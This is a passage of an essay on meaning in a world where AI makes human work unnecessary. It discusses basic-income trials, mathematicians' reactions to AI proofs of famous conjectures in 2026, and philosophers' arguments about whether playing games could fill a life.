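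Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the others, and the share of them in the labour market was about 4 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. People also used a phone app to record what they did on randomly chosen days. Most of the extra time went to leisure, with no noticeable increase in time spent with their children, exercising or improving themselves. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but were not clearly more likely to start one.

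Employment fell mainly among younger recipients. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job, and found no statistically significant effect on those over 30. Some of the younger recipients may have been studying, but the evidence for that is weak.

Recipients' well-being was higher than the control group's during the first year, then fell back to the control group's level even though the money kept coming. This closely matches the simple model of adaptation.

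A German trial had a very different result. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) followed 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years and about 1,600 who did not. All of them lived alone at the start and had modest incomes. Over the three years, recipients' life satisfaction averaged 0.43 standard deviations higher than the control group's. If scores follow a bell curve, the average recipient was more satisfied than about two-thirds of the control group. Recipients' sense of purpose in life was 0.25 standard deviations higher. They also slept longer, saw more of their friends and gave away 7 or 8 per cent of the money.

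Most of them also kept working. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on employment and only a small shift towards part-time work that could have been due to chance. Recipients worked an average of 40 hours a week, according to DW, and were more likely than the control group to change jobs or start studying. Susann Fiedler, one of the researchers, says in WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) that "even the option of being able to leave" changes how people experience their work. In terms of self-determination theory, the money may have given them more autonomy in jobs they already had.

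Recipients did adapt in one respect, as their extra satisfaction with their income shrank over time. But their overall well-being did not follow the simple model, which predicts that people who have got used to extra money will feel worse once it stops than they did before it started. Eighteen months after the last payment, recipients still had higher well-being than the control group, by almost as much as during the trial. Bohmann and colleagues found that recipients had saved about a third of the money, which would have softened the loss, and that some had used the three years to make lasting changes.

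The researchers suggest that the American payments did less for well-being because they went to households averaging three people, which left each recipient less money to use as they wished. Another possible reason is that Germany provides almost everyone with health insurance. Both explanations are plausible, but the countries and participants differ in many other ways. The German result is also based on only 107 recipients, chosen from more than two million volunteers for a well-publicised study of basic income. These recipients may have been unusually ready to use the money well. Bohmann and colleagues argue that neither a wish to please the researchers nor disappointment in the control group is likely to explain the result.

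Other trials don't suggest that people stop working in large numbers either. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, found 30 randomised American pilots that had published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. That average counts every pilot equally, regardless of size, and the fall that Vivalt and colleagues found deserves more weight because their trial was so big.

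None of these payments was enough to make work unnecessary for long. A 30-year-old who knows that the money will stop in three years has good reason to keep a job, and the American recipients looked harder for work in the final year. A lifelong payment that covered everything might have a much larger effect.

### Losing work and being freed from it

Some people without jobs are miserable and others are content, so joblessness alone can't explain the difference. The two groups differ in at least four ways.

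| Group | Money | Choice about working | Status without a job | Do most people their age work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Less than before | Very little | Often low | Yes |
| Retired people | Usually a pension | Often some | Respectable | No |
| Lottery winners | More than before | More than before | Rarely tested, as most keep working | Yes |
| Guaranteed-income recipients | More, for a few years | More than before | Rarely tested, as most keep working | Yes |

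People in a post-instrumental world could have plenty of money if its wealth were shared. This would remove one of the main hardships of Marienthal, where many families barely had enough to eat. But lost income explains only part of what unemployed people suffer. Many studies find that they are less satisfied with their lives than employed people with the same income.

Choice would be harder to preserve. The money made it easier for the German recipients to leave a job or to stay in it. People whose work AI has made worthless would be free to stop, but they would have no real option to keep doing work that others need. Even if they were as rich as the lottery winners, they would in that respect be more like the unemployed, who also did not choose their free time.

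Whether others still work affects how people feel about not working. In a 2003 study of British panel data, Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt people less when unemployment was high in their region or when their partner was also out of work. If nobody had a job, the stigma of not working, which seems to lift at retirement, might never arise. But in Marienthal, most of the village was out of work and people still lost heart, though they were also very poor and lived in a country where men were still expected to earn a living.

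Some of what Jahoda thought a job provides could come from elsewhere. A choir that rehearses every Tuesday gives its members a timetable, company and something to do. Status might come from singing well. Collective purpose is the hardest of the five to replace, because it partly means being useful to others, and with AI, people would need little from one another.

The evidence from people without jobs is misleading in both directions. Unemployed people are poor and looked down on, so their experience may make life without work seem worse than it would be if nobody had to work. Retired people's experience may make it seem better, because they can still do things that others rely on and can look back on decades in which their work was needed. Some of the respect they receive is for those decades, and many feel they have earned their rest. The first generation freed from work by AI might share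 that feeling, but their grandchildren would have no working life to look back on.

Lottery winners and people with a guaranteed income are less free from the need for effort than the table suggests. They still pay other people to grow their food and treat their illnesses. The winners can do useful work if they want to, and even those who never work have to practise if they want to play the piano. In a society where nobody's effort was needed, the reliance on other people's work, the chance to do useful work and the need to practise would all disappear at once, so combining the experiences of people who have lost only some of these may give the wrong answer.

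## What happened to mathematicians when AI began solving their problems?

In 2026 research mathematicians faced the loss of one of these, the chance to do work that others need. In six months AI went from settling its first fairly famous conjecture to proving theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Mathematicians still had salaries and colleagues, and could still think about whatever they liked. Chess and Go players had been through something similar, but nobody needed the results of their games. Mathematics is serious work that many people also love for its own sake, so it is the best test so far of how people react when machines overtake them at such work.

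### From May to November

On 20 May a model from OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet. Howlett writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that a few months earlier such a result could have earned a young mathematician a coveted job. Days after the Jacobian result, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, told the largest mathematics congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

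On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the models proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the equations break down. A dispute over credit followed because Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a rival proof.

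On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the manuscripts fell into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. OpenAI included complete computer-checked proofs with 42 per cent, and withdrew three proofs within days. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

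Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on 20 November, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Few people had expected it so soon. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof.

### What people said they had lost

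After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas wrote that he never again expected to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). He can still prove theorems, but he expects that AI could have proved them without him, which is premise 2 of the redundancy argument applied to his own career.

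In *What's not new*, an essay written before the announcement, Shalit (2026) observes that hardly anyone ever cared about a typical pure mathematician's work, and jokes that he had his own existential crisis decades ago. He is right that most pure mathematics had little practical use before AI. But even a theorem that only a dozen specialists wanted needed somebody to prove it. Aaronson can lose the importance of being needed in this way, even if his theorems were never important for any other reason.

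Steven Strogatz of Cornell told Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, about a different loss. More than two thousand years ago, Archimedes wrote that there would be "no lack of discoverers" to add to his theorems. Strogatz feels that Archimedes was writing to people like him, and that mathematicians share one effort across the centuries. In terms of self-determination theory, he fears for relatedness, the sense of connection to others, more than for competence, so neither a guaranteed salary nor a better proof would help.

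Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal (the highest honour in mathematics) in 2022, cried on the night of the October release and woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on a blog for mathematicians, Xiaolei Wu recalls opening OpenAI's list on the last day of a holiday in China and finding on it almost all the major open problems in group theory, Wu's field. Wu had expected this to happen about a year later.

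Losing a field can hurt in at least two ways. A person can lose status when expertise that took decades to build stops earning respect, and can lose a reason to work when the questions they most wanted to answer are gone. Duminil-Copin didn't distinguish between these losses in his remark, and he may not have separated them in his own mind.

The students had more practical worries. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley. He warned them that they might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist". They were angry and interrupted every slide with questions. Much of their fear was about making a living, and shared wealth could remove that fear in a post-instrumental world. But Henry Bradford, another contributor to the collection, worries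 that bright young people may no longer have enough incentive to spend years learning the craft, which would be a problem for motivation even if everyone had an income.

Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student, had already written in July of "a profound spiritual crisis". He feared that the struggle to find a proof, and the judgement and feeling that go into it, would become a quaint craft that mathematics no longer needed. He describes losing a sense of meaning, though a student who expects to need an academic job also has reason to worry about getting one.

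For some mathematicians, the main loss is the pleasure of solving problems. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes Jacob Tsimerman, one of the 2026 Fields medallists, as loving above all to solve hard problems and to be the first to do so. This motivation is close to Nguyen's achievement play, and AI threatens it directly, as it did for Lee Sedol. A few hours after receiving his medal, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI, Coda Story reports. His reasons may have had little to do with enjoyment, because he has also written at length about his fear that AI could kill everyone.

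Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, and his group had tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people find proofs. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that "one of the main motivations for our work has disappeared" because language models can now prove theorems without those insights. He still thinks it would be interesting to understand how people find proofs.

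All these people were reacting partly to what they expected AI to do in the future. In October the model had failed to settle most of the problems OpenAI gave it, so people still had plenty to prove. But motivation can fall well before people are redundant, because someone choosing a problem that might take five years has to guess what AI will be able to do by then.

### What people gained

AI also gave some amateurs more to do. Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which professionals had failed to settle for decades. Futurism describes a 23-year-old with no formal mathematical training who used it on one of Erdős's problems. Neither would have had much chance of making such a discovery a few years earlier. This opportunity may not last, because a company that can run its model on thousands of problems has little need for an amateur to pick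 one.

Professionals also felt excitement. Strogatz told Thompson that he was exhilarated on some days and discombobulated on others. Roman Sauer was stunned to find that a trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, had turned up in the AI's solutions to two very different problems. He concluded that mathematicians should "radically expand" their view of what they do rather than retreat to whatever still seems uniquely human.

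### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter. Tao, one of the signatories, posted the full text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). He had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

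The medallists explain in their letter that famous problems have served as "landmarks and lighthouses". A solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists therefore call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and say that AI companies have turned the tool into the goal. They warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground". They also complain that companies rush to announce results without explaining the ideas or crediting earlier work.

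They accept that AI could speed up genuine understanding, and say the outcome will depend largely on the people who control it. The letter contains nothing about the joy of solving problems and very little about jobs. It defends the purpose of mathematics, which is a question of value, and leaves open whether mathematicians will still want to do it.

Gowers agreed with much of the letter but refused to sign it, mainly because he thinks mathematicians have different motivations. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others try to understand in order to solve problems. He is closer to the second group and did not want to suggest that such a temperament is wrong. After an AI proves a result, mathematicians who mainly want to understand still have a great deal to do, but those who mainly want to solve the problem no longer have it to solve.

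M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, also found the letter unsatisfying. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding results. Postdocs' careers depend on their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. He argues that it would be strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at what it rewards.

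### Theorems or understanding?

The mathematician Bill Thurston wrote, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis (2026) took up this view in *The fall of the theorem economy* in April, before the summer's proofs, and illustrated it from his own career. One of his best theorems was easy to prove, but it was hard to sense that something like it should be true and to invent the concepts that made it easy to state. He never published that work in a journal, though others built on its definitions. He won far more status by using one of those definitions to solve a well-known conjecture.

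If Thurston was right, AI has taken over something less important than it seems. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) even calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) make this idea more precise by distinguishing two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is a chain of steps that a machine can check without understanding any of them. An *intelligible* proof also contains ideas that people can grasp and use elsewhere. In the past, logical proofs were usually intelligible too, because nobody could write a very long one without some idea of why it worked, but AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible.

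The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example. After the Lean check, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him and Tao's proposal that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first and more on digesting proofs, with the aim of finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

Mathematicians can come to understand proofs that AI produces. The October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked out how the proof worked within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The AI's proof gave them a hard and worthwhile task, though the task was to understand the proof rather than to find it.

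Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, is more hopeful than the medallists. She contrasts a "checklist" model, in which progress means solving famous problems, with one in which mathematics is open-ended and depends on what people want and experience. On the second model, AI begins a new stage of mathematics but cannot finish the subject. Timothy Nguyen (not the philosopher of games) similarly argues that ideas of proof have changed before, and that nobody mourns the skill of finding longitude now that satellites do it. Both work for DeepMind, so they have an interest in this view, though that doesn't make it wrong.

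Nguyen's example is less comforting than he intends. Satellites showed sailors where they were, which was what they wanted to know, but mathematicians wanted to know why something is true, and so far they have not learned that from the Riemann proof. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that people who lack understanding can't even work out which answers they need.

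But the argument that mathematicians are needed to understand proofs holds only while AI can't explain them. Doğan doubts that AI will become superb at proofs and stay poor at everything else. If a model rewrote the Riemann proof as a clear 300-page book, nobody would need a person to digest it for them. De Toffoli and Duede reply that mathematicians also ask new questions, build theories and educate one another, but AI might do much of that as well.

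AI threatens the hope of giving the world an understanding it lacked, but the wish to understand for oneself would remain. An AI can write an explanation, but it can't understand it for the reader. Logan Graves, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, expects human mathematicians to become something like priests and then monks. The retired engineer is already in that position. Most of the theorems in her textbooks are older than she is, and she never expected to be the first to prove any of them.

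### Why mathematicians can't just do what chess players did

Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes proof "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and chess players recovered from Kasparov's defeat. De Toffoli and Duede see some truth in the advice that mathematicians, like chess players, should keep playing, but they think it is an unnecessary retreat because mathematics is not a game. Mathematics and chess also differ in ways that make the advice harder for mathematicians to follow.

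Only one person or machine can be the first to prove a conjecture, whereas a chess player can still win games however many an engine has won. Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent a long time on a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His draft was more than 900 pages long and, by his own account, still far from ready when Alpöge made his announcement. If Masullo completes it, people may learn more from his proof than from the AI's, but he will not be first. Even claiming to have a proof can discourage others from writing one. Bessis once announced a theorem at the bottom of a slide without writing down the proof, and now thinks he removed anyone else's incentive to do so.

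The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, points out that people have always used up problems by solving them. Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven prize problems in 2002, and no medallists wrote a letter objecting. But Perelman left the other six, and nobody expected him to solve them soon afterwards.

Chess also has a rule against engines, but mathematics has no such rule. Gans notes that the prize problems never excluded computers. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares AI to doping that some institutions now supply to their researchers without limit. A doped athlete, though, breaks a rule and can lose the medal. Mathematicians could set up a journal for unaided work, but that would not stop a company from publishing the same theorem a week earlier.

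Mathematicians also earn their living differently from chess professionals. Spectators pay to watch people play chess, and their preference for human players protects the best professionals' incomes. Universities pay mathematicians partly for results, which AI can now supply. They also pay them to teach, which may protect their incomes for longer than research does. Gallagher recalls passing on critical thinking and the joy of discovery as half of what made hers the ideal job.

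Gans has a simpler suggestion, which is to pretend that no solution exists and work on the problem anyway. Gowers's childhood shows that this can be worthwhile. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes, a case that Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier. He wrote down cubes and took the differences between them, then the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125

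7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

He discovered that if you take the differences between consecutive *n*th powers, then the differences between those, and so on, you always reach a row of the same number, *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He had proved nothing about Fermat's theorem, but he later understood the topic much better than if he had only been taught it.

However, Gowers didn't know that Euler had preceded him, and he hoped to solve a problem that no one had solved. An adult who knows that an AI has the answer can't have that ignorance or that hope. Gans concedes that people have trouble with self-control and may need an extra push. The experiments in which people gave up sooner after getting answers from AI suggest that he is right to worry.

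### What the evidence can't yet show

Nearly everything known about mathematicians' reactions comes from what they chose to write or tell reporters, and people who cried have a more memorable story than people who calmly went back to work. The blog's collection also dates from the first days after the October release, before anyone had had time to adjust.

The medallists' letter had more than 7,200 signatories within five days, but signing a statement about the purpose of mathematics doesn't mean that someone has lost the will to do it. *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) asks mathematicians about their views, jobs and circumstances, which could help to separate lost interest from fear of losing a livelihood. But Hagen says it is not meant to be rigorous. When a reader asked for proper statistics, he replied that he understood other people were planning a survey with social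 scientists.

Behaviour would be better evidence, but it is slow to appear. Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026) was part of a late-October series for people considering or doing a doctorate, published then because application deadlines were approaching. Students who apply this winter will mostly start in autumn 2027, and many had prepared for years before the Navier–Stokes proof. A fall in their numbers could also reflect worries about jobs more than a loss of interest in the subject.

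The known departures are few and hard to interpret. Tsimerman and Ono both went to AI companies, where they may do as much mathematics as before. Other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics in September to protect human work, which they had begun preparing to do before the Navier–Stokes proof. Peter Scholze, who signed the letter, still thinks about his ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can, according to a statement published by the University of Edinburgh's School of Social and Political Science.

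Researchers could learn more by following the same mathematicians for several years and recording how much time they spend on problems without AI, especially problems that AI has already solved. They would have to ask separately about enjoyment, standing and job security, since a tenured professor can stop enjoying the work and still have a secure job. The study would need to last years because distress in the first months may fade, as it does after some losses, or last, as it often does after unemployment. Lee Sedol did not retire until three years after AlphaGo beat him, and mathematicians will not reach the same point after the Navier–Stokes proof until September 2029.

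## Could playing games fill a whole life?

Gans advised mathematicians to pretend that a solved problem is still open and work on it anyway, which would turn mathematics into a game. In *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines a world where people would have to treat every task this way. He claims that a life of playing games is "the ideal of existence", which goes much further than the common view that games are worth playing.

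### Suits's argument

The book is mostly a dialogue, and its hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and starves in winter. Suits's grasshopper dies on principle, believing that people work only so that one day they can stop. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* includes a passage in which he compares work to preventive medicine, which would ideally make itself unnecessary.

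Suits then asks what people would do if they reached that point. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, examines his assumptions in detail. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In Utopia, machines that respond to people's thoughts supply everything anyone wants, and everybody enjoys perfect mental health.
2. Nobody therefore needs to do anything for the sake of a result, so whatever people still do, they must value for itself.
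3. Most of the serious things people value for themselves would disappear too. Nobody could do good by preventing evil, because there would be no evil. Art would lose its subject, which is conflict and longing. Science and philosophy would end because people would already know everything.
4. With nothing to strive for, people would find life unbearable.
5. Games give people something to strive for even when they need nothing, because players choose their own obstacles.
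6. So games are what would make life in Utopia worth living.

Big Sky Ideas' *The Grasshopper* (2012) quotes the grasshopper's version of the last two steps, that playing games keeps "enough effort in Utopia to make life worth living".

In one of Suits's examples, John Striver is bored and decides to build a house, though he could have one just by thinking of it. He picks a design that will stretch his skill as a carpenter but that he can manage. In another, William Seeker wants to solve a scientific problem and refuses to look up the known answer. By Suits's definition both men are playing a game, because they have chosen obstacles they could easily avoid. Suits thinks that every trade would become a sport in this way, including law, business administration and car repair. The retired engineer is already in Seeker's position when she works through a proof that an AI could show her.

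### Is there really nothing else to do?

The claim that art, love and the search for knowledge would disappear is the weakest step in the argument. Two friends having dinner are not trying to overcome an obstacle, and neither is someone listening to a symphony. *Are there really games in Utopia?* (Erspamer and Ridge, 2021) points out that Suits thinks such things depend on some kind of scarcity. But people with no troubles could still enjoy each other's company, and they could be moved by a story about a shipwreck without ever having been in danger.

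Contemplation is also hard to remove from Utopia. Aristotle distinguished activities that end when they reach their goal, as a drive to Toronto ends in Toronto, from activities that are complete at every moment. He put contemplation in the second group and thought it was the best thing a person could do. If people in Utopia already knew everything, they could make no more discoveries, but they could still think about what they knew.

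Suits partly concedes this. He says games need not be the only occupation in Utopia, though they would be the essential one. On this more modest reading, people would still have friends and music, but only games would give them anything to strive for.

Suits's claim that only games would be left to strive for in Utopia depends on his assumption that everyone there is psychologically perfect. An AI that met every practical need would not by itself stop friends from quarrelling or ensure that a shy person's love was returned. People could still strive to be patient or to repair a friendship, and these efforts would not be games. Bostrom's post-instrumental world would therefore leave people more to strive for than Suits's Utopia does, unless they also let machines alter their minds. Games would not have to fill a whole life, but they would still have to replace most of the work, chores and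 study people do now.

### Would the games be good enough?

Several philosophers have argued that Suits's definition of a game is incompatible with his vision of Utopia, but they disagree about which of the two to change.

Erspamer and Ridge argue that Suits's definition of a game contradicts his description of Utopia. Suits says that the rules of a game must forbid efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and he defines efficiency as using as little as possible of some limited resource. Nothing is limited in Utopia, so nobody there could be inefficient, and therefore nobody could play a game.

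One possible answer from Suits is that games create their own scarcity. A card game allows only 52 cards, even though the world has plenty more. Erspamer and Ridge reply that this doesn't help. If the golfer's goal is to get balls into holes, people in Utopia can do so instantly and without limit. If the goal is to win at golf, the rules don't forbid any quicker way of winning, because nobody can win by breaking them. They suggest adopting the philosopher Thomas Hurka's amendment, which defines games in terms of difficulty. A hole-in-one is difficult however many golf balls there are. Suits would have to give up a technical definition, but the change would leave nearly everything that matters to his argument intact.

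Deborah Vossen also argues that the definition needs to change because it is too narrow to include the magnificent and significant games that Utopia would require.

Yorke thinks the problem lies in Suits's vision. Suits expects people to react badly when they first have nothing to do, like Alexander the Great with no more worlds to conquer, and believes some would kill themselves. He imagines letting them act out their old jobs as "occupational methadone" until they are ready for better games, which nobody has thought of yet. Yorke argues that if nobody today can know what those games would be like, there is no good reason to believe that playing them is the ideal life. But if the new games were much like present ones, people might eventually tire of them.

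This dilemma is more serious for people who live for thousands of years. Nobody could exhaust chess, Go, sailing and mountaineering in an ordinary lifetime. Even Tinsley never came close to running out of positions in checkers. Suits also describes "open" games with no set end, such as a table-tennis rally that both players try to keep going. These games might last longer, but a rally offers little to fill a life.

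Yorke keeps part of Suits's idea. He thinks the vision of Utopia can guide today's game designers toward games that develop human capacities. That seems useful even if no one ever lives there.

### Why a worthless goal can be worth pursuing

Suits needs to explain why playing games would be a good way to live and not just a way to pass the time. Hurka gives a fuller explanation in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*. He thinks playing a good game well is valuable in itself for two reasons, though he doesn't think games are the best thing in life.

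Good games are difficult, and Hurka, like Bradford, thinks people achieve more when they do something difficult. He thinks much of this difficulty comes from the number of smaller goals a person has to reach on the way to a larger one. Rock, paper, scissors involves almost none, so he thinks there is little value in playing it. A golfer, however, has to drive the ball a long way, place it accurately, escape from bunkers, putt, and plan how to do all this.

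Hurka illustrates the point with a simple model. Suppose the engineer proves a theorem by first proving two smaller results, each of which depends on two smaller ones still. She has reached seven goals. Each counts for one unit of value, plus one more for every goal she reached as a means to it:

- the four smallest results count for 1 each, which makes 4;
- the two in the middle count for 3 each, which makes 6;
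- the theorem counts for 7.

The total is 17, while seven unconnected results would be worth only 7. If she got the theorem by asking an AI, she would have one result with nothing beneath it, worth 1. If she failed only at the last step, she would have 10. So the result matters even in a game, though its value to her comes almost entirely from how she reached it. Hurka doesn't take the numbers literally, and he would give more credit for goals that require varied skills or great precision.

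His other reason is that if difficulty is good, loving it for its own sake is also good, just as it is good to be pleased by someone else's happiness. Golfers who play for love have both kinds of value, while a professional who cares only about the money has just the value of doing something difficult.

Hurka thinks games show this kind of value especially clearly because their goals are worthless. When a farmer harvests a crop by hand, people notice that it will feed his family and may overlook the value of his skill. Getting a ball into a hole has no value in itself, so any value in golf has to come from the process.

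But Hurka also concedes that if two activities are equally difficult and one of them also does great good, that one is better, both in itself and for its results. This counts heavily against Suits. Hurka thinks Kasparov deserves less admiration than Nelson Mandela. People in Utopia could go through all the steps that farmers and doctors now take, but if they could produce food or cure diseases by pushing a button, they would not really be feeding or curing anyone. Because their world would already be perfect, they could not have the good of bringing about something valuable that would not otherwise exist.

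Hurka compares this with compassion. Compassion for real pain is a good thing to feel, and a world without pain can't contain it, but few people would bring back pain to have it. He thinks a world of games might likewise be better on balance than one where people are needed. If he is right, the engineer could live very well and still lack something she had when people relied on what she built.

People who are bad at games may find Hurka's account discouraging, since it says that most of a game's value comes from succeeding at something difficult. Tasioulas disagrees in the paper's other half, arguing that the main good in a game is play itself. On that view, a beginner who enjoys the game but loses still gets most of what makes it worth playing.

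### Games as an art, and the danger of scores

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who distinguished striving play from achievement play, thinks Hurka overemphasizes difficulty. Moontower Meta's *Agency as Art*, a reader's notes on Nguyen's book *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), records his objection that if difficulty were the main value of games, people would always do better to choose something equally difficult that is also useful. The objection would be weaker in a post-instrumental world, where there would be no useful option, but Nguyen also has a richer account of what games offer.

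He argues that games are an art form whose medium is agency. A designer decides what players will want, what they can do and what obstacles they will face. For an hour, a chess player cares about trapping a king and does little but calculate ahead. The same person might spend the next evening at a bluffing game, trying to read people's faces. Just as a painting can record what someone saw, a game can record a way of acting and let other people try it. Players can also find beauty in what they do themselves, as when a climber feels her balance shift exactly as the rock requires.

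In *Defending Games*, Nguyen says that games can be valuable for many reasons, including achievement, beauty, education and fitness, as long as the value is tied to the struggle. Bostrom's fitness pill would remove only some of these reasons. Nguyen's account therefore leaves people more reasons to play than Hurka's does, and more reason to play many different games.

Nguyen also warns about carrying the attitude of a game into the rest of life. Part of the pleasure of a game is that success is so clear. Outside games, people have to weigh things that are vague and hard to compare, such as health, friendship and understanding, so a simple score can be a relief. Someone may buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up caring about their step count, or start a course out of curiosity and end up caring about the grade. Nguyen calls this *value capture*, in which a simplified measure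 replaces a person's richer values.

In *The Score* (2026), he asks why scores are delightful in games but so often deadening in schools and workplaces. Players can usually choose a game, try it for an evening and then stop caring about the points, but students and employees can't easily ignore the numbers that others use to judge them.

That is a problem for a life made up entirely of games. A player who stops caring about the points needs something else to care about, such as whether the evening was fun or whether a friend felt left out. Those concerns come from outside the game, and people use them to decide whether to play again. If every part of life had a score, nobody would have an independent way to tell that a game had become bad. Someone else might make that judgment for them, such as a company that made more money the longer people played.

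### Games or merging with machines

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher compares games with a very different response to being outdone by AI. He argues that people should welcome the end of paid work but worry about machines taking over other parts of life, because people may lose their connection to the good things that happen. If an AI cures a disease, patients recover, but no person can take pride in curing them.

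One way to keep that connection is to merge with machines, through brain implants or other ways of closely joining human and computer. People could then go on making discoveries and running their own affairs, which would preserve more of what they now value than retreating into games would. Danaher finds this option attractive but doubts that it is practical or would make life as good as promised. People might have to keep upgrading themselves to compete, which would be another form of work, and they could become dependent on whoever supplied the technology.

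Correspondence chess is another reason for doubt, because its best players ended up with almost nothing to add to their engines. A closer merger between person and AI might work better, because the person would understand the ideas and not just approve them. But if the engineer's implant made every theorem easy, her proofs would be less of an achievement on Hurka's account, and she would still need a new source of difficulty.

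Danaher's preferred alternative is what he calls a virtual utopia. An activity is virtual in his sense if little depends on its outcome, with or without a headset, so football and amateur carpentry both qualify. The stakes are artificial, but people's skill, friendships, courage and generosity can be real. He also wants people to be free to form communities with different ideals and leave the ones that don't suit them, an idea he takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick.

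Filling a life with games has the practical advantage that people already know how to play them. Danaher describes the drawback on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), where he writes that games in Suits's Utopia can be fun, but "nothing of value hinges on success".

### Would such a life be trivial?

Suits ends his argument with a similar doubt. The grasshopper imagines that people in Utopia come to think a life of only games is "scarcely worth living". Some persuade themselves, and then others, that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers, and eventually they ban the computers. In time everyone again believes that carpentry and science are vital, and games go back to being pastimes. Mitchell quotes this ending in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* and reads it mainly as a comment on how societies come to treat some activities as serious and others as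 trivial.

The story is about felt meaning. It suggests that people might be unable to enjoy a life of games once they recognized it as one, but it doesn't show that they would be right to find it worthless. They might be making the same mistake as someone who thinks a symphony is pointless because it ends in silence.

A critic can argue that someone who spends forty years getting balls into holes is wasting his life, just as the man who counts blades of grass seems to be. On Hurka's model, the two differ because the grass counter repeats the same small step and learns many unconnected facts, while a golfer or chess player combines many different skills in a plan. If that is what separates them, playing a game need not be trivial just because its goal is.

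This reply answers the comparison with grass better than it answers the wider complaint that nobody would be worse off if the player had stayed in bed. Even in games, other people often are worse off when a player stays away. A footballer who doesn't turn up lets down ten teammates, and a chess player who doesn't turn up leaves her opponent with no one to play. But the team needs the footballer only because its members decided to play, and an AI might take his place.

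Another objection is that games get their value from skills that people once needed. Running, wrestling and archery were useful for hunting and war, and Striver's carpentry would copy a trade. His grandchildren, who had never known a time when people had to build houses, might see it as historical re-enactment. Hurka himself wonders why people admire weightlifting and boxing but not pie-eating contests, and whether the only difference is that the first two have longer traditions.

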